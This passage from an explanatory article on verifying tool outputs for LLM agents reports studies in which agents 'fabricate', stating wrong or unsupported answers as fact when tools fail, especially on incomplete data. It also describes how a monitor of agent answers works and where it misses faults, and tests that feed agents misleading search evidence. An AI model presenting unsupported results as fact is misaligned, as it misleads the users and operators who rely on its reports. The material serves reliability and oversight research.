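| Graded comparison, up to 512 queries per tool | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Exact comparison, up to 32 queries per tool | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

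Exact comparison needed far fewer test queries than graded comparison, though still about seven for every real call. It needed fewer because a conversion tool returns several fields, and changing one of them makes the whole answer unequal but only slightly different on a graded scale. The benchmark's task success rate was 100% with and without wrong values, so an operator relying on it would not have noticed the errors.

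All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test queries never reached the fault. One calculated a property of a stored matrix, but the test queries named matrices that did not exist, so the original and the altered tool returned the same error. The other was a batch converter for which the system could generate only seven different queries. More queries of the same kind would not have helped.

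Replay detects whether a tool's answers have changed, not whether they are wrong. Suppose the building firm records 32 prices and replays them later. If the supplier reprices 3% of products a day, about 26% of the prices will have changed after ten days, and the system will refuse a working tool. If the database freezes right after the recording, every answer will match and the broken tool will pass indefinitely. Replay suits calculators, unit converters and other tools whose correct answers stay the same.

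### Checking answers against tool outputs

An operator can also check whether the agent's final answer follows from the outputs it received. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested this kind of check on agents working with real files, databases and a local web server. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and made tools fail in nine ways, for 2,100 runs in total. An agent could get the right answer, admit that it had failed, or "fabricate", meaning it stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

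| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete or degraded data | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Malformed output | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Permission denied | 15% | 78% | 7% |
| Timeout | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Network error | 14% | 28% | 58% |
| Login required | 13% | 53% | 33% |
| Script ends with an error | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Not found | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Database locked | 6% | 39% | 55% |

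Incomplete data, the least visible fault, led to by far the most fabrication. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. "Fabrication" is a little harsh here, since the agent correctly added up what it had received. To confirm that the content of the response affected fabrication, the researchers made the same calls fail in different ways. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 20% when it returned an empty result and 16% when it refused access.

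The monitor has two parts. Once an error appears, a stronger language model reviews each step and can send the agent advice. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code checks whether the main values appear in any tool output and recalculates sums and averages from the retrieved data. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the right question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise.

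The researchers turned to code because an earlier version, which asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated, often vetoed right answers. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. The new monitor reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised the share of right answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Supervision took a lot of computation, averaging 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent itself.

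On incomplete data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the final language-model check did not reduce it (40.7%). The supervisor acts only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 incomplete-data runs. The code checks didn't help much either, because the agent's total followed correctly from the rows it had. An instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall, but not on incomplete data, where the rate was 40%. Reasoning seemed to help, since removing it raised fabrication on incomplete data from 38% to 52%.

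The building firm's stale price would pass this monitor, because 89 euros appears in the tool's output. The monitor might even make over-trust worse. If an agent correctly rejected a wrong output and answered from its own knowledge, the monitor would veto the answer because it appears in no tool output. Such checks make more sense when the main risk is that the agent invents results than when the tool itself is wrong.

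### Checking what an action did

When a tool performs an action, an operator can often check the result directly. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, studied calls that time out after the action has happened. An agent that retries such a call may send a customer two welcome messages. Their software first checks whether the message has gone out, and retries only if it hasn't.

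In a simulation with frequent faults, this reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% in a customer-registration task and from 76% to 20% in an invoicing task. The share of successful registrations rose from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and with fewer faults two of the reductions in duplicates were not quite statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from the check, since in a separate comparison a version that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for checking and retrying and 58% for retrying blindly.

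These checks confirm whether an action happened, so they don't directly apply to a wrong price, which involves no action. Their general approach of checking a source other than the tool's own reply is still useful, though it can fail if that source is a copy of the data that hasn't updated yet.

### Rejecting an output is only half a repair

An agent still has to answer after it or a filter rejects an output. Zhang and colleagues tested two simple fixes on HotpotQA, with misleading evidence in 30%, 50% or 70% of search results. A prompt warning that tool feedback might be unreliable raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The other fix drew two results for each query and passed one to the agent only if the two shared at least half their words. Otherwise, the agent was told there were no results.

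The filter rejected every misleading result, but it also rejected many good ones. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's scores and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's, and the loss of good results largely explains the drop. If a share c of results is misleading, both draws are good with probability (1 − c)². The filter should therefore accept 49%, 25% and 9% of results at the three levels, and in the Qwen runs it accepted 51%, 23% and 8%. At the middle level, it rejected about half of the good results.

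In Kawada and Kellis's notation, G is the agent's score with no evidence, P⁺ its score with good evidence and P⁻ its score with misleading evidence. The filter replaces P⁻ with G when a result is misleading, and replaces P⁺ with G when it discards a good one. If each question needed a single search, the filter would change the score by

c(G − P⁻) − c(1 − c)(P⁺ − G)

The HotpotQA scores for G, P⁺ and P⁻ (22.3, 44.8 and 4.7 for Qwen, and 2.9, 39.1 and 0.1 for Llama) give these predictions:

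| Misleading results | Qwen, predicted change | Qwen, measured | Llama, predicted change | Llama, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | +0.6 | +0.5 | −6.8 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +3.2 | +3.6 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +7.6 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −4.8 |

The formula overestimates Llama's losses, probably because agents can search several times per question, but it gets every sign right. Llama can rarely answer correctly on its own, so it gains little from rejecting a bad result and loses a lot from rejecting a good one.

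Zhang and colleagues found a similar split among Qwen's own questions. At the 70% level, the filter raised success by 27 percentage points on questions that Qwen could answer in a separate test without evidence, and lowered it by about 1 point on the others. The losses on hard questions were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and the results did not consistently meet the statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance. The gains on easy questions are more convincing, especially at high levels of misleading evidence.

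### Why repeating a query is not enough

The filter worked because it drew its two results independently. If a broken tool gives the same wrong answer every time, the two results will agree and the filter will pass them on. The calculator in Zhang and colleagues' pilot was broken in this way, storing each wrong result and returning it again for the same expression, but they did not test the filter on it.

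A second call to the frozen price tool likewise returns 89 euros whatever the true price, so it adds no evidence. In Kaynar and colleagues' runs with incomplete or malformed data, agents seldom repeated the affected call more than once. Repeating it more often would have helped little, because the faults persisted from one call to the next.

A source with different data can expose a consistent fault. Suppose the frozen tool is right on 40% of fast-moving goods, a second price tool with its own data is right on 90%, and when both are wrong they name the same price one time in ten. The tools then agree on about 37% of lookups, and the price is right in 98% of those cases. When they disagree, the second tool is right about 85% of the time. An agent that always believed the second tool would be just as accurate overall, at 90%, but comparing the two shows which answers need a further check. The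 operator can also infer from frequent disagreement that at least one tool has a problem.

### Planted queries and the cost of checking

The most direct test is to plant queries whose correct answers the operator already knows. Unlike replay, this compares the tool's output with the truth, so it would catch the frozen database as soon as the price of a product in a planted query changed. The operator has to keep the answers current and choose queries that resemble real use, or the test can fail, as *ProbeID*'s results with the stored matrices show.

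Checking prices and finding faults late both cost money. Suppose the building firm looks up 200 prices a day, 20 of them for fast-moving goods. A check costs 4 euros in staff time and a wrong price costs 10 euros. If the tool's error rate on fast-moving goods rises from 2% to 60%, the firm loses an extra 116 euros a day (20 × 0.58 × 10). Assume this happens once in a 250-day working year.

If detection takes n checks and the firm makes k checks a day, it finds the fault after n/k days. Its yearly cost is

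4 × 250 × k + 116 × n/k

which is lowest when k is √(116n/1,000). Random spot checks need about 140 results to reveal this change. The best rate is then four checks a day, or 2% of lookups, for a total of about 8,100 euros a year. Checking every lookup would cost 200,000 euros. If the firm plants its queries among fast-moving goods, it needs only about four results. The best rate falls to two checks every three days and the yearly cost to about 1,400 euros.

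Random checks aren't obviously worthwhile in this example. If site managers' complaints would reveal the fault within sixty days anyway, running no checks would cost about 7,000 euros, which is less than the best program of random checks would cost. Planted queries on fast-moving goods would still save several times what they cost. (A real freeze would cause damage more gradually and take longer to detect.) But queries about copper pipe would never reveal a fault that affects only screwdrivers, so some checks should go to randomly chosen products.
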